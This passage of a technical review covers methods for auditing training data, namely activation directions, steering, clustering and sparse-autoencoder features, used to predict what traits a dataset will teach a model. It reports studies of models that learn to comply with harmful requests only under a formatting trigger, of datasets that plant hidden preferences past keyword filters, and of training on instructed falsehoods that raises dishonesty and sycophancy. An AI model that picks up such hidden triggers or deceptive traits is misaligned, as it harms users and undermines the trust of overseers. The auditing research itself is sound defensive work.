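The auditor can measure how far a difference vector extends along the direction, or how closely it points the same way. These can give opposite rankings. Suppose activations had only two dimensions and the trait's direction were (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. Pair A has the difference vector (1.0, −0.5) and pair B has (0.2, 0.15). Their projections are

A: 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5

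B: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.25

so A ranks first. The cosine divides each projection by the length of the difference vector, which is about 1.12 for A and 0.25 for B. That gives about 0.45 for A and 1.0 for B, so now B ranks first.

The two responses in pair A differ a lot, but only partly in the trait, while those in pair B differ slightly and only in the trait. Ranking by projection therefore risks flagging pairs that differ in many ways besides the trait, and ranking by cosine risks flagging pairs so similar that the model would learn little from them. *Concept Influence* uses projections and Goodfire uses cosines. An auditor can compute both with almost no extra computation, but where the rankings differ, retraining is the only way to tell which is better.

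### Centring and length

Activations usually have a large component that all texts share, and it can dominate the cosine. Suppose the dataset's average activation is (10, 2), and the two vectors from the example are two responses' deviations from that average. The responses' full activations are then (11.0, 1.5) and (10.2, 2.15), and their cosines with the direction are 0.87 and 0.91. Subtracting the average first, which is called centring, restores the values of 0.45 and 1.0. Centring doesn't affect a ranking by plain projection, because it lowers every score by the same amount, 9.2 here. Difference vectors don't need centring, because the shared component already cancels.

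A few coordinates with very large values can dominate the cosine as well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared the directions of a base model and its successors. With raw activations, the cosine for one family of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts used. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation made the measurement much more stable.

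A single average score may not be enough for a dataset that mixes subjects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) built 20 datasets of wrong answers, with five levels of wrongness in each of mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Within each subject, projections onto a dishonesty direction tended to rise as the answers got worse. But the subjects started from different baselines, and even the most wrong sports dataset scored below the overall average. Across all 20 datasets, the dishonesty projection had a correlation of only 0.05 with how misaligned the trained model became. The correlation was 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism, so the problem was worse for some directions than for others. An auditor can reduce the problem by ranking examples within each subject, or by subtracting the score of a matched control, such as a correct answer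 to the same question.

Length causes two problems. The first is that averaging over tokens dilutes a short passage in a long response. If a flattering sentence of 20 tokens projects at 2.0 per token and the rest of the response at zero, a 40-token response scores 1.0 and a 400-token response scores 0.1. Some researchers read only the last token or the last few, which avoids this dilution but may miss what came earlier. Preliminary experiments by Mahadik and Skapars suggest that reading the last token can help probes carry over between datasets, but they have not compared the options systematically.

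The other problem is that preference data often favours longer responses, so the direction can partly reflect length. In MultiPref, a preference dataset that *BA-DPO* (2026) analysed, judgments favoured the markedly longer response by 2.7 to 1, and DPO on this data made a small model's answers about 96 tokens longer. A direction taken from answers before and after such training would partly measure length, so it would match any pair whose chosen response is longer. One remedy is to build the direction from answers of similar length. Another is to control for length afterwards, as *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) does with a regression like the one Movva and colleagues used.

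### Choosing a layer and checking it by steering

Researchers mostly read activations from layers near the middle of the model or somewhat later. *Concept Influence* used layer 20 for a Qwen model and layer 16 for a Llama model, while Mahadik and Skapars used layer 14 of a smaller Llama. The exact layer may not matter much. Tsatsos chose the layer that best separated safe from unsafe prompts in held-out groups, which ranged from layer 12 to layer 23 in Llama 3.1 8B depending on the groups held out. Using one fixed layer for each model family gave much the same results. Choosing the layer before looking at the flagged examples is more important, because an auditor who tries every layer can usually find one that flags what they expected.

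A direction might separate two sets of responses because of something the model never uses when it writes. Steering is a more demanding test, in which the direction is added to the model's activations. If the model then shows the trait, the direction affects its behaviour. Adding too much of the direction produces nonsense. Moskvoretskii and colleagues set the amount as a fraction of the activations' typical length, so that they could compare checkpoints whose activations differ in scale.

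Goodfire tested layers 16 to 26 this way and found that 19 and 20 had the strongest effect. Adding the layer-20 direction to the pre-DPO model made it comply with many more harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction, but hardly any more when they didn't. This is good evidence for the direction because adding it reproduced the specific behaviour, not just a general willingness to comply. It doesn't show that the training data pushed the model along that direction, since other directions might produce the same behaviour.

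### Which checkpoint should the auditor read?

Before a training run, the auditor can only use an earlier checkpoint, so it matters whether the trait's direction already exists there. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for their four directions in 17 checkpoints from the pre-training of Olmo 3 7B. Such early checkpoints can't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character with the trait and let the model continue the text. They found usable directions after 0.22% of pre-training, although the humour direction had barely emerged by the end of pre-training.

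The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pre-training, an angle of more than 70 degrees. They could still steer the fully post-trained model towards the trait, though directions from later checkpoints did so more strongly. The results were broadly similar for another model, Apertus 8B, except that directions for the evil trait from most of its pre-training had almost no effect on the post-trained version.

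These experiments measure how well a direction steers the model, not how often the trait appears. In Olmo 3, steering towards sycophancy became less effective at the DPO stage, yet Blank and colleagues found that the model abandoned correct answers more often after that stage. An auditor therefore can't use steering strength as a substitute for measuring the trait.

A direction used to score data also has to separate texts accurately. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. On Olmo 3 7B, the error fell from 0.286 early in pre-training to 0.111 in the released base model, and fell further after post-training. So probes on a later checkpoint can be more accurate, at least for truth.

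To test whether a probe needs replacing when the model changes, Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to recognise the unsafe prompts in XSTest, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained on the outputs of a reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But the chance that a random unsafe prompt outscored a random safe one was 88% to 93% on the base models and changed by less than three percentage points on the successors. Much of the rotation was apparently in directions that the probes ignore.

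The ranking transferred better between models than the probe did between datasets. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sounded dangerous but were harmless, which is a serious weakness in an audit for overrefusal. A classifier that used only the characters in the prompt performed nearly as well on OR-Bench as the weakest of the four probes, so auditors should run a text-only baseline on the same data to see what the activations add.

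This evidence supports starting with the checkpoint from just before the audited stage, since that checkpoint already has usable directions for many traits. If training produces a trait nobody anticipated, the auditor can build a new direction for it afterwards, as Goodfire did.

### Predicting behaviour before training

If the activations a dataset produces in a model reflect what the dataset teaches, adding them to a model that hasn't been trained on it should imitate the effect of training. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested this idea in *From Data to Behavior* (February 2026). They run every example in a dataset through the model, take the activations at the last token, and average them at each layer. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and check whether its answers change.

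The main test used four datasets that made models favour pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK, although the text appeared unrelated to these targets. A keyword filter and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target when asked for its favourite animal, place or leader.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
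| UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. For Reagan, the method got the direction right but missed almost all of the effect. For New York City, it predicted a rise, but the rate collapsed. Training on a control dataset with no hidden preference also cut the New York City rate, to 0.8%. Most of the collapse therefore came from fine-tuning itself, and adding an average to the activations can't reproduce that effect.

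The close predictions are also less impressive than they look, because Wang and colleagues tried multipliers between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. An auditor who hasn't yet trained the model couldn't choose the multiplier this way. In a separate test on instruction data that included safety topics, adding twice the average raised unsafe answers from 40.75% to 47.25%, but subtracting the same amount raised them to 48%. At least in that case, disturbing the activations in either direction seems to have weakened the model's safety training. The method took 449 seconds on the panda data, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning, but it gives one prediction for a whole dataset and doesn't identify the examples responsible.

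Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a harder case for any score computed before training. They taught a model false versions of 12 facts, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, using two sets of answers for each. They produced one set by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, and the other by describing a world in which it was true. They removed these prompts before fine-tuning, so both sets contained only questions answered as if the falsehood were true. Training on the answers from the model told to assert a falsehood caused more misalignment than training on the other set for 11 of the 12 facts.

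On the seven facts where Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared the two sets' projections, both sets scored higher than true answers on dishonesty, hallucination and manipulativeness, so the activations did reflect the falsehood. But the projections were too similar for an auditor to tell which set was worse. The clearest difference was on sycophancy, which the researchers suspect reflects the compliant tone of answers written under instruction. Asking the untrained model how far it believed the false fact could not have separated the sets either, since both contain the same false claim. The misalignment did correlate with how strongly the model still represented the true fact after training. For the answers written under instruction, the correlation across the facts was 0.96, leaving out one outlier.

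## Can clustering activations find subsets that teach a value?

Unlike scoring examples along a direction, clustering doesn't require an auditor to know which trait to look for. It groups examples with similar activations, and the auditor then reads each group to find out what its members have in common. K-means, the most widely used method, starts with k provisional centres and assigns every example to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its examples and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

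Clustering can miss a value because examples with similar activations mostly share a subject. A flattering answer about tax law is much closer to a blunt answer about tax law than to a flattering answer about poetry. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* shows how easily shared content hides a difference. Chosen and rejected responses to the same prompt became indistinguishable once the averaged activations included those from the prompt.

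Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, ran into the same problem in a study of sycophancy. They used 948 situations in which someone is under pressure to agree, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading results. Gemma 2 9B processed each situation under four personas. Three described people who give in, one to keep things friendly, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. The fourth, a balanced, honest person, served as a neutral baseline.

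Changing the persona in the same situation made very little difference to the activations, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Jain and colleagues therefore subtracted the baseline's activations from each other persona's activations in the same situation. After this subtraction, the average vectors for the three kinds of sycophancy had cosine similarities of only 0.63 to 0.87 with each other at layer 18, and K-means sorted the examples into the three kinds without error.

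### Topic against trait

To see why subtracting helps, suppose activations had two dimensions, one for topic and one for trait, and a dataset had four preference pairs.

| Chosen response | Its activations | Rejected response's activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law, flattering | (10, 1) | (10, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Tax law, blunt | (10, −1) | (10, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Poetry, flattering | (−10, 1) | (−10, 0) | (0, 1) |
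| Poetry, blunt | (−10, −1) | (−10, 0) | (0, −1) |

K-means groups examples to minimise the total squared distance to their cluster centres. Splitting the chosen responses by topic puts the centres at (10, 0) and (−10, 0) and gives a total of 4. Splitting them by trait puts the centres at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and gives a total of 400. K-means therefore separates tax law from poetry, and the two tax answers have a cosine of 0.98 even though one is flattering and the other is blunt. For the difference vectors, splitting by trait gives a total of zero, so the flattering answers end up together.

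This works only when the two responses in a pair cover the subject to the same extent, and a refusal often mentions the subject only briefly. If the rejected responses were refusals at (7, 0) and (−7, 0), the differences would be (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Splitting these by topic gives a total of 4 and splitting by trait gives 36, so K-means would group the pairs by topic again. When one response in each pair is a refusal, the clusters may therefore still reflect what the user asked about.

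Two features of Jain and colleagues' experiment made the groups easier to find than they would be in training data. The researchers read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had replied, and the prompt included a description of the persona that was the same in every situation. Training records contain no such description. K-means recovered the three kinds of sycophancy even without the subtraction, so the subject matter was less of an obstacle here than the figure of 0.99 suggests. The persona description also makes the comparison with reading the text uneven, because the LLM judge saw only the replies. It identified the persona in only 57.8% of cases, where guessing among five options would give 20%.

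Jain and colleagues checked whether the persona descriptions explained the result. They wrote 80 situations without personas, and a classifier trained on these separated the three kinds of sycophancy with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. However, each kind had its own sort of situation, such as a vulnerable friend or a hostile colleague, so the classifier may have detected the situation instead of the sycophancy. A classifier trained on the persona data did little better than chance (33%) on the new situations. When the researchers standardised each set of activations separately, its accuracy rose to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22. So the activations probably do distinguish kinds of sycophancy, but less cleanly than the perfect clusters suggest.

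### When clusters don't follow the subject

Activations don't always cluster mainly by subject, and the way researchers summarise them may matter as much as the subtraction. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) had eight models solve 3,800 mathematics problems and clustered the solutions. In many clusters, the solutions shared an approach, such as checking every case or isolating a variable, and not just a topic such as algebra.

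For each part of the network, Goudarzi and colleagues multiplied the average size of the activations by the size of a gradient. They did not record the activations' direction, which probably discarded much of the information about the subject. Clustering each of the five problem collections separately also held the subject partly constant. In seven of eight model conditions, asking for a different approach to the same problem often moved the solution to another cluster, while rewording the problem mostly did not. They studied only mathematics and did not test whether the same summary would bring out flattery or needless refusal.

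### Replacing the rejected response

Instruction data has one response per prompt, so the auditor has to supply a second response whose activations can be subtracted from those of the first. The auditor can use the model's own answer to the same prompt, as the projection difference does, but that answer may be shorter or have fewer headings than the dataset's response, and the clusters can reflect those differences. A version of the dataset's response rewritten to remove the trait would be a closer match, but the auditor would first have to decide which trait to remove.

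After training, the auditor can also cluster examples without a second text, using the shifts in activations between checkpoints that Rosser and Lee use to rank examples. Another option, which takes less compute, is to subtract the average activations of examples on similar prompts. This removes the topic, but also any trait shared by all the examples on that topic. If every medical answer in a dataset is overcautious, subtracting the medical average hides the overcaution.

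The choice of model also matters for preference pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* studied PRISM, a dataset whose annotators come from many countries, and found that chosen and rejected responses had distinct average activations in a pre-trained model. The gap shrank or disappeared in post-trained versions. An auditor looking for preferences unlike those the model already learned may therefore get clearer groups from an earlier checkpoint.

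Difference vectors from real preference data vary along some axes that match recognisable qualities, such as humour. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed these vectors for 550,000 pairs and found the perpendicular axes along which they varied most, without using any labels for humour, creativity or safety. With activations from a small reward model, one axis picked the preferred response in 96% of test pairs about humour, compared with 69% for a standard reward model trained on the same data. Another axis was best for linguistic creativity, with 88.5% accuracy.

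These are the best results among 100 axes, so they are partly due to luck. But with about 80 test pairs per category, the best of 100 axes would reach only about 64% by luck alone. The analysis doesn't fix the sign of an axis, so it can find an axis for humour without showing whether the data rewards or penalises jokes. To find out, an auditor has to read pairs from both ends of the axis.

### Matching pairs to changes in behaviour

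Clusters of training pairs show what the data contains, but not which parts of it the model learned. In February 2026, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire proposed an unsupervised method that compares the data with what changed in the model, and tried it on OLMo 2 7B and its preference data.

Xiao and Aranguri first take a random sample of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt i, they compute the difference in activations between the model's answers after and before DPO. They averaged these differences for Goodfire's probe, but here they keep each one as a separate vector, b_i. They also compute a difference vector, d_j, for each training pair j in a random sample.

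The researchers then fill a matrix with the cosine between every b_i and every d_j, with a row for each test prompt and a column for each training pair. An entry is positive if the model's answer changed in the direction that the pair rewards, and negative if it changed in the opposite direction. For example, if the model now answers a harmless question at greater length, that question's row will have positive entries for pairs whose chosen response is longer.

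In random order, the matrix would look like noise. Xiao and Aranguri reorder both the rows and the columns with Ward's method, which builds clusters from the bottom up. Every item begins as its own cluster. At each step, the method merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between items and their cluster centres. For clusters A and B with n_A and n_B members and centres c_A and c_B, the added distance is

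(n_A · n_B / (n_A + n_B)) · ‖c_A − c_B‖²

The merging continues until one cluster remains, and the mergers form a tree. Ordering the rows and columns by this tree places similar ones side by side, so matching groups of prompts and pairs appear as coloured blocks.

Two of the blocks contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. In one, the chosen responses complied and the rejected ones refused, so the pairs rewarded the new behaviour. In the other, the chosen responses refused, so the pairs rewarded refusal even though the model learned to comply. Another block reflected formatting changes, and another reflected longer greetings.

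An auditor who deleted both harmful-request blocks would remove the pairs that teach refusal along with those that teach compliance. The blocks also don't show why the model learned to comply rather than refuse. More pairs might have taught compliance, or compliance might have been easier to learn.

### Could the clusters have revealed the behaviour?

Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that clustering alone would have rediscovered the narrower behaviour behind Goodfire's probe, which was complying with harmful requests only when they came with a formatting instruction. The blocks mixed these prompts with ordinary harmful requests, so an auditor would have learned that the model had become more compliant but might have missed the trigger. The researchers first noticed the behaviour because the LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts that caused it share a very specific format. They suggest that automated tools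 for interpreting clusters could solve this problem.

The test prompts also limit what clustering can find. If none of the sampled prompts triggers a behaviour, the matrix has no row for it, however many training pairs teach it. Using all the training pairs instead of a sample would not fix this, and it would take a lot of computation. A standard implementation of Ward's method computes the distance between every pair of items, which is about 71 billion distances for the 378,000 training pairs in this dataset.

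There is also no causal evidence for the clusters, because Goodfire's retraining experiments edited pairs ranked by a probe and did not test the blocks. The method is therefore more useful for suggesting what to investigate than for deciding what to delete.

### Choosing the number of clusters

K-means needs the number of clusters in advance. With Ward's method, the auditor can choose it afterwards by deciding where to cut the tree. In both cases, a common guide is the silhouette score. For each example, let a be the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is

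(b − a) / max(a, b)

and its average over all examples is close to 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart.

Clusters with a high silhouette score aren't necessarily useful. In the toy example, splitting the chosen responses by topic gives a silhouette of 0.90 and splitting them by trait gives −0.45, so an auditor who trusted the score would choose the topic split. The score can also be low for correct clusters. At layer 18, the kinds of sycophancy that Jain and colleagues studied had a silhouette of only 0.365, even though K-means separated them perfectly.

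Goudarzi and colleagues used silhouette scores to choose between 5 and 12 clusters. They compared each result with 200 random partitions that had the same cluster sizes, and the real clusters scored higher every time. This is weak evidence, because K-means places nearby examples together and would beat random partitions even on data with no natural groups. A stricter test would compare the real clusters' silhouette scores with those from K-means on artificial data without such groups.

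*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) used labels to choose the number of clusters, picking the number that brought each cluster's rate of false answers closest to 0% or 100%. Small clusters can reach those extremes by chance, so this rule tends to favour many clusters. Even with the help of labels, the clusters showed no obvious pattern. The most visible structure was a horn shape, which came from the way activations change from layer to layer.

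### Stability

If a cluster reflects something real in the data, it should still appear when the method or layer changes. The table shows how well three methods recovered the three kinds of sycophancy in Jain and colleagues' data, before and after removing what the situations had in common. The measure is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping.

| Method | Layer 18, before | Layer 18, after | Layer 22, before | Layer 22, after |
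|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spectral clustering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Spectral clustering links each example to its nearest neighbours and cuts the network where the links are weakest. The subtraction helped spectral clustering most, at layer 18. HDBSCAN groups examples in dense regions and can leave outliers unassigned. At layer 22, it merged two kinds of sycophancy that K-means still separated.

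Jain and colleagues could see which method had failed because they knew the correct grouping, and they set the number of groups for K-means to find. An auditor of real data knows neither the correct grouping nor the number of groups. The auditor can cluster several random halves of the data, at two or three layers, and keep only the groups that recur. A group that recurs may still not reflect a trait, because topics also produce recurring groups.

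### Rare subsets

Clustering is least reliable for small subsets. Suppose K-means divides 260,000 preference pairs into 12 clusters of about 21,700 each. Giving a subset of 260 pairs its own centre lowers the total squared distance by roughly 260 times the square of the subset's distance from its current centre. Splitting an ordinary cluster in half lowers the total by about 21,700 times the square of each half's distance from the middle. The subset must therefore be about nine times as far from its current centre as each half is from the middle before giving it a centre lowers the total more than the split does.

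Ward's method has a similar weakness. Merging a group of 3 pairs with one of 300 at a distance of 2 adds about 12 to the total, while merging two groups of 150 at a distance of 1 adds 75. The method would therefore merge the small group first, although it is twice as far away. The auditor can still find the small group lower in the tree, but there are many more branches to read there.

Using more clusters helps. With 1,000 clusters, the average size falls to 260 pairs, but someone then has to interpret 1,000 groups. Sampling makes small subsets even harder to find, because a random sample of 1,000 pairs would contain on average only one member of a 0.1% subset, and one pair cannot form a cluster. To look for subsets this small, an auditor should cluster the whole dataset, or first narrow it to the part where something seems wrong.

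### Naming the clusters

A clustering method returns only lists of examples, so a person or a language model has to work out what the examples in each list have in common. Language models readily find a theme in almost anything, so a control is important. Goudarzi and colleagues showed two LLM judges the five solutions closest to each cluster's centre. They counted a cluster as coherent only if at least four of the five shared a specific approach, and they did not accept a label that only repeated the topic. The judges found 77% to 82% of the real clusters coherent, compared with 6% to 11% of bundles of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters.

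This control is easy to copy for preference data, but the examples nearest the centre are the most alike, so a name based on them may not fit the rest of the cluster. The auditor can test the name on members the judge hasn't seen, much as Movva and colleagues tested their feature descriptions on other pairs.

Names also need to distinguish each cluster from its neighbours, or many of them will end up as "helpful answers". *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) had a language model name 64 clusters of tokens, arranged in 12 larger groups. It prompted the model to give contrastive names and to rely most on examples that clearly belonged to a cluster. For preference pairs, the model also needs the prompt, both responses and the label. For the same reason, Bhalla and colleagues, who cluster SAE features, keep a feature's overall activity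 separate from the difference between chosen and rejected responses.

Judging a cluster is partly a question of values, which no clustering score can settle. For example, one pair in the OLMo 2 data rewards writing a poem that mocks a public figure's appearance. One auditor might call a cluster of such pairs "compliance with harmful requests", while another might call it "willingness to write satire" and leave it alone.

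### Finding harmful examples without clusters

An older method avoids clusters and looks for the direction along which the dataset varies most. Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, call it SAFT. They take an embedding z of each example from inside the language model and subtract the dataset's average. They then find the direction v, of length 1, that makes the sum of the squared projections as large as possible. This is the first singular vector of the data, and an example's score is

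s = (z · v)²

SAFT removes examples that score above a threshold, assuming that harmful examples lie furthest from the average and so determine the direction. This fails in the toy example because the direction of greatest variation is the topic, and all four chosen responses score 100. Squaring the projection also gives the same score to examples at opposite ends of the direction. With difference vectors, this would group pairs that teach a trait with pairs that teach against it.

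Choi and colleagues tested SAFT on sets of 3,000 questions and answers, 10% to 30% of which were harmful. When 25% were harmful, a fine-tuned Llama 2 gave harmful answers 39.9% of the time. Removing the examples SAFT flagged reduced this to 28.8%, the 27.8% relative reduction that the paper highlights. Removing the same number at random reduced it to 37.9%, so SAFT's selection accounts for about nine percentage points of the drop. On 3,000 dialogues from HH-RLHF, removing flagged examples reduced the rate from 18.7% to 14.8%, but random removal reduced it to 16.3%.

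SAFT was only moderately good at telling harmful examples from benign ones. At best, a random harmful example outscored a random benign one 69% of the time, and 46% of the examples SAFT flagged were benign. Adding more directions made it less accurate. It also used 100 labelled examples to choose the threshold and the number of directions, so it wasn't fully unsupervised.

Its assumption becomes much less plausible for rare subsets. In the toy example, the topics have a variance of 100. To contribute as much variance, a subset that makes up 0.1% of the data would have to be about 316 units from the average, more than 30 times as far as the topics are.

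Several later methods use labelled examples to find the direction. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which aims to preserve a safety model's behaviour during fine-tuning, takes the difference between the average harmful and benign activations and amplifies it fivefold. The amplification ensures that harmfulness dominates the main singular vectors, which SAFT cannot guarantee. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trains a classifier on safety-related neurons from every layer to detect harmful text.

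*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to SAFT's original purpose. It uses two reference sets with the same harmful instructions, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals. It chooses the layer that has the most effect on needless refusals when slightly strengthened or weakened. An example's score is its cosine similarity at that layer to the average compliant answer minus its cosine similarity to the average refusal. Because both reference sets use the same instructions, the subject largely cancels out, as it does in a preference pair.

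The method flagged examples in Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, that did not look harmful. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples raised its rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 3.5% to 39%, compared with 18.5% for 1,000 random examples. This is good evidence that the flagged examples can weaken refusals when a model trains on nothing else. Filtering flagged examples out of larger datasets had a smaller effect. On another benchmark, the rate was 10.25% after filtering a coding dataset, compared with 14.5% for a random baseline. For a medical dataset the figures were 10.25% and 11%, and for a mathematics dataset both were 14.5%.

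## Do clusters of interpretable features predict what training teaches?

Clusters of raw activations tend to reflect the subject of a conversation, and someone has to work out afterwards what each cluster means. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are more convenient to start from because a person can already recognise many of them. Bhalla and colleagues use these features to predict, before training, what a model will learn from a preference dataset. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the Olmo 3 instruction data, ran all the Olmo 3 preference pairs through the resulting model, and recorded which features were active in each prompt and response.

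Bhalla and colleagues use an SAE with about 65,000 features, some of them very narrow. For example, it may have one feature for bold type in Markdown and another for bold type in LaTeX. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it makes broad behaviours hard to see in a list of individual features. The team therefore clusters features that tend to be active at the same time, then looks for patterns in two ways, one starting from the prompts and the other from the responses.

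### Starting from the prompts

The prompt-conditioned pipeline measures how chosen responses differ from rejected ones for a particular kind of prompt. For each pair of responses, Bhalla and colleagues record how strongly or how often each feature is active in the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. They then subtract each feature's rejected value from its chosen value.

They then cluster the features twice. A prompt cluster A contains features that are active on the same prompts, such as requests for taboo fiction. A response cluster R contains features whose differences rise and fall together across pairs, such as those for the phrases of a refusal. Each pair gets a score for how strongly its prompt expresses A, and a score u for how much more its chosen response expresses R than its rejected response does. The researchers select the pairs that score highest on A and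 calculate

Δ(A, R) = average u in the selected pairs − average u in all other pairs.

A large positive value suggests that the data teaches the model to express R in response to prompts of type A. An average over the whole dataset can't show this, because if chosen responses contain more refusals overall, the data may reward refusing dangerous requests, harmless ones, or both.

Differences between kinds of prompt can even cancel out. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied datasets in which one model writes every chosen response and a smaller one writes every rejected response, as in about half of the Olmo 3 pairs. Suppose that the larger model uses some style in a fraction p_c of its responses and the smaller one in a fraction p_r. The best guess at the label from that style alone is then right with probability

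1/2 + 1/2 · |p_c − p_r|.

Suppose the larger model uses bold type in 80% of its mathematics answers and 40% of its advice, while the smaller model uses it in 40% of its mathematics answers and 80% of its advice. If the dataset has equal amounts of each subject, both models use bold type 60% of the time, so overall it doesn't predict which response was chosen. Within each subject, however, it predicts the chosen response 70% of the time, so a model can learn to use bold type in mathematics and avoid it in advice.

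Formatting can almost completely reveal which answer was chosen and which was rejected. Curci and colleagues trained classifiers on only the formatting of answers to school mathematics problems. For two pairs of models, the classifiers ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% and 100% of the time. Training on this kind of data also worked badly. OLMo 2 1B lost 0.14 points on average on benchmarks when the data came from a single pair of models, but gained 4.8 points when many models answered the same prompts and an LLM judged the answers. Curci and colleagues blame the stylistic shortcuts, though they did not test this by removing the styles from the data.

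### Grouping the pairs before using the labels

The feature-conditioned pipeline groups the pairs by what their responses contain, then measures which side the labels favour in each group. Bhalla and colleagues first link features that are often active in the same texts, keeping the strongest 1% of links. They then divide the linked features into 814 clusters with an algorithm that finds communities in networks.

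For each preference pair and each feature cluster, they add up how often the cluster's features are active in the two responses:

s = sum over the cluster's features of (frequency in chosen + frequency in rejected)

Swapping the labels doesn't change this total. K-means groups pairs with similar totals into 512 clusters, with a median size of 401 pairs. The researchers leave out the 12,993 pairs (5%) whose responses activate these features least, so the audit doesn't cover them.

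Ignoring the labels at this stage avoids a circular result. Suppose each of 100 pairs has one response that refuses to write a violent story and one that writes it, and a coin toss determines which is labeled chosen. Clustering on the difference between chosen and rejected responses would produce two groups of about 50 pairs, one in which the chosen response refuses and one in which it complies. Each group would appear to teach a strong lesson, although the labels are random. Clustering on s would put all 100 pairs in one group, where the two kinds of pair roughly cancel out.

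Once the groups are fixed, the labels come in. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the features in cluster R gives u for that pair. For a group of pairs B, the statistic is

Δ(B, R) = average u inside B − average u outside B.

The subtraction removes differences that occur throughout the dataset. For example, chosen responses are often longer, which makes many features more likely to pass the threshold. When Curci and colleagues generated responses with the same two Qwen models that the Olmo developers used, the larger model's response was longer 81% of the time.

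The subtraction can also hide a preference that all groups share. If the labels favour bold type equally in every group, Δ is zero everywhere, although the model will probably learn to use more bold type. The sign of Δ can be misleading too. If u averages 0.10 inside a group and 0.30 outside it, Δ is −0.20, but the chosen responses in that group still show the feature more often than the rejected ones. An auditor should therefore check both Δ and the average inside the group.

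The 814 clusters and 512 groups form more than 400,000 combinations, and some will have a large Δ by chance. Bhalla and colleagues calculate Δ separately on the even and odd rows of the dataset. They keep combinations for which the two values have the same sign, and rank them by whichever value is smaller. About half of all combinations with no real effect would pass the sign test by chance, so most of the filtering depends on the ranking. Near-identical prompts can also end up in both halves, so an effect may replicate only because the dataset repeats a template.

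### Testing the predictions

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on the preference data with DPO. They took prompts from the same dataset, had the model answer them before and after DPO, and ran the answers through the SAE. For each feature cluster, they compared the predicted change (the difference between chosen and rejected responses in the data) with the actual change in the model's answers. For the prompt-conditioned pipeline, they made the same comparison for pairs of a prompt cluster and a response cluster.

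The predictions had an R² of 0.9 for the feature-conditioned pipeline and 0.58 for the prompt-conditioned one. An R² of 1 would mean that they account for all the variation in the actual changes. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the size of the prompt clusters. Many cover only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

An R² of 0.9 is good evidence that the model as a whole moves towards what distinguishes the chosen responses. It is weaker evidence about any particular cluster, because a few widespread changes, such as more formatting, could produce much of the fit. Since the test prompts came from the training data, the result also doesn't establish that the same changes appear when users ask about other things. And it can't identify which pairs caused a change, because that would require retraining without them.

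The result also doesn't show that an auditor needs the model's own activations. Features learned from text embeddings, like those of Movva and colleagues, might predict the changes just as well, but Bhalla and colleagues did not test this. Goodfire, the company behind the research, is building the method into a product called Silico, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Companies pay $1,000 a month per user for Silico, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer.

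Anyone repeating the experiment would also need to know which SAE produced these figures. The paper's main text describes one trained on layer 24, but its appendix describes one trained on layer 20 with a different mix of texts.

### What the clusters contained

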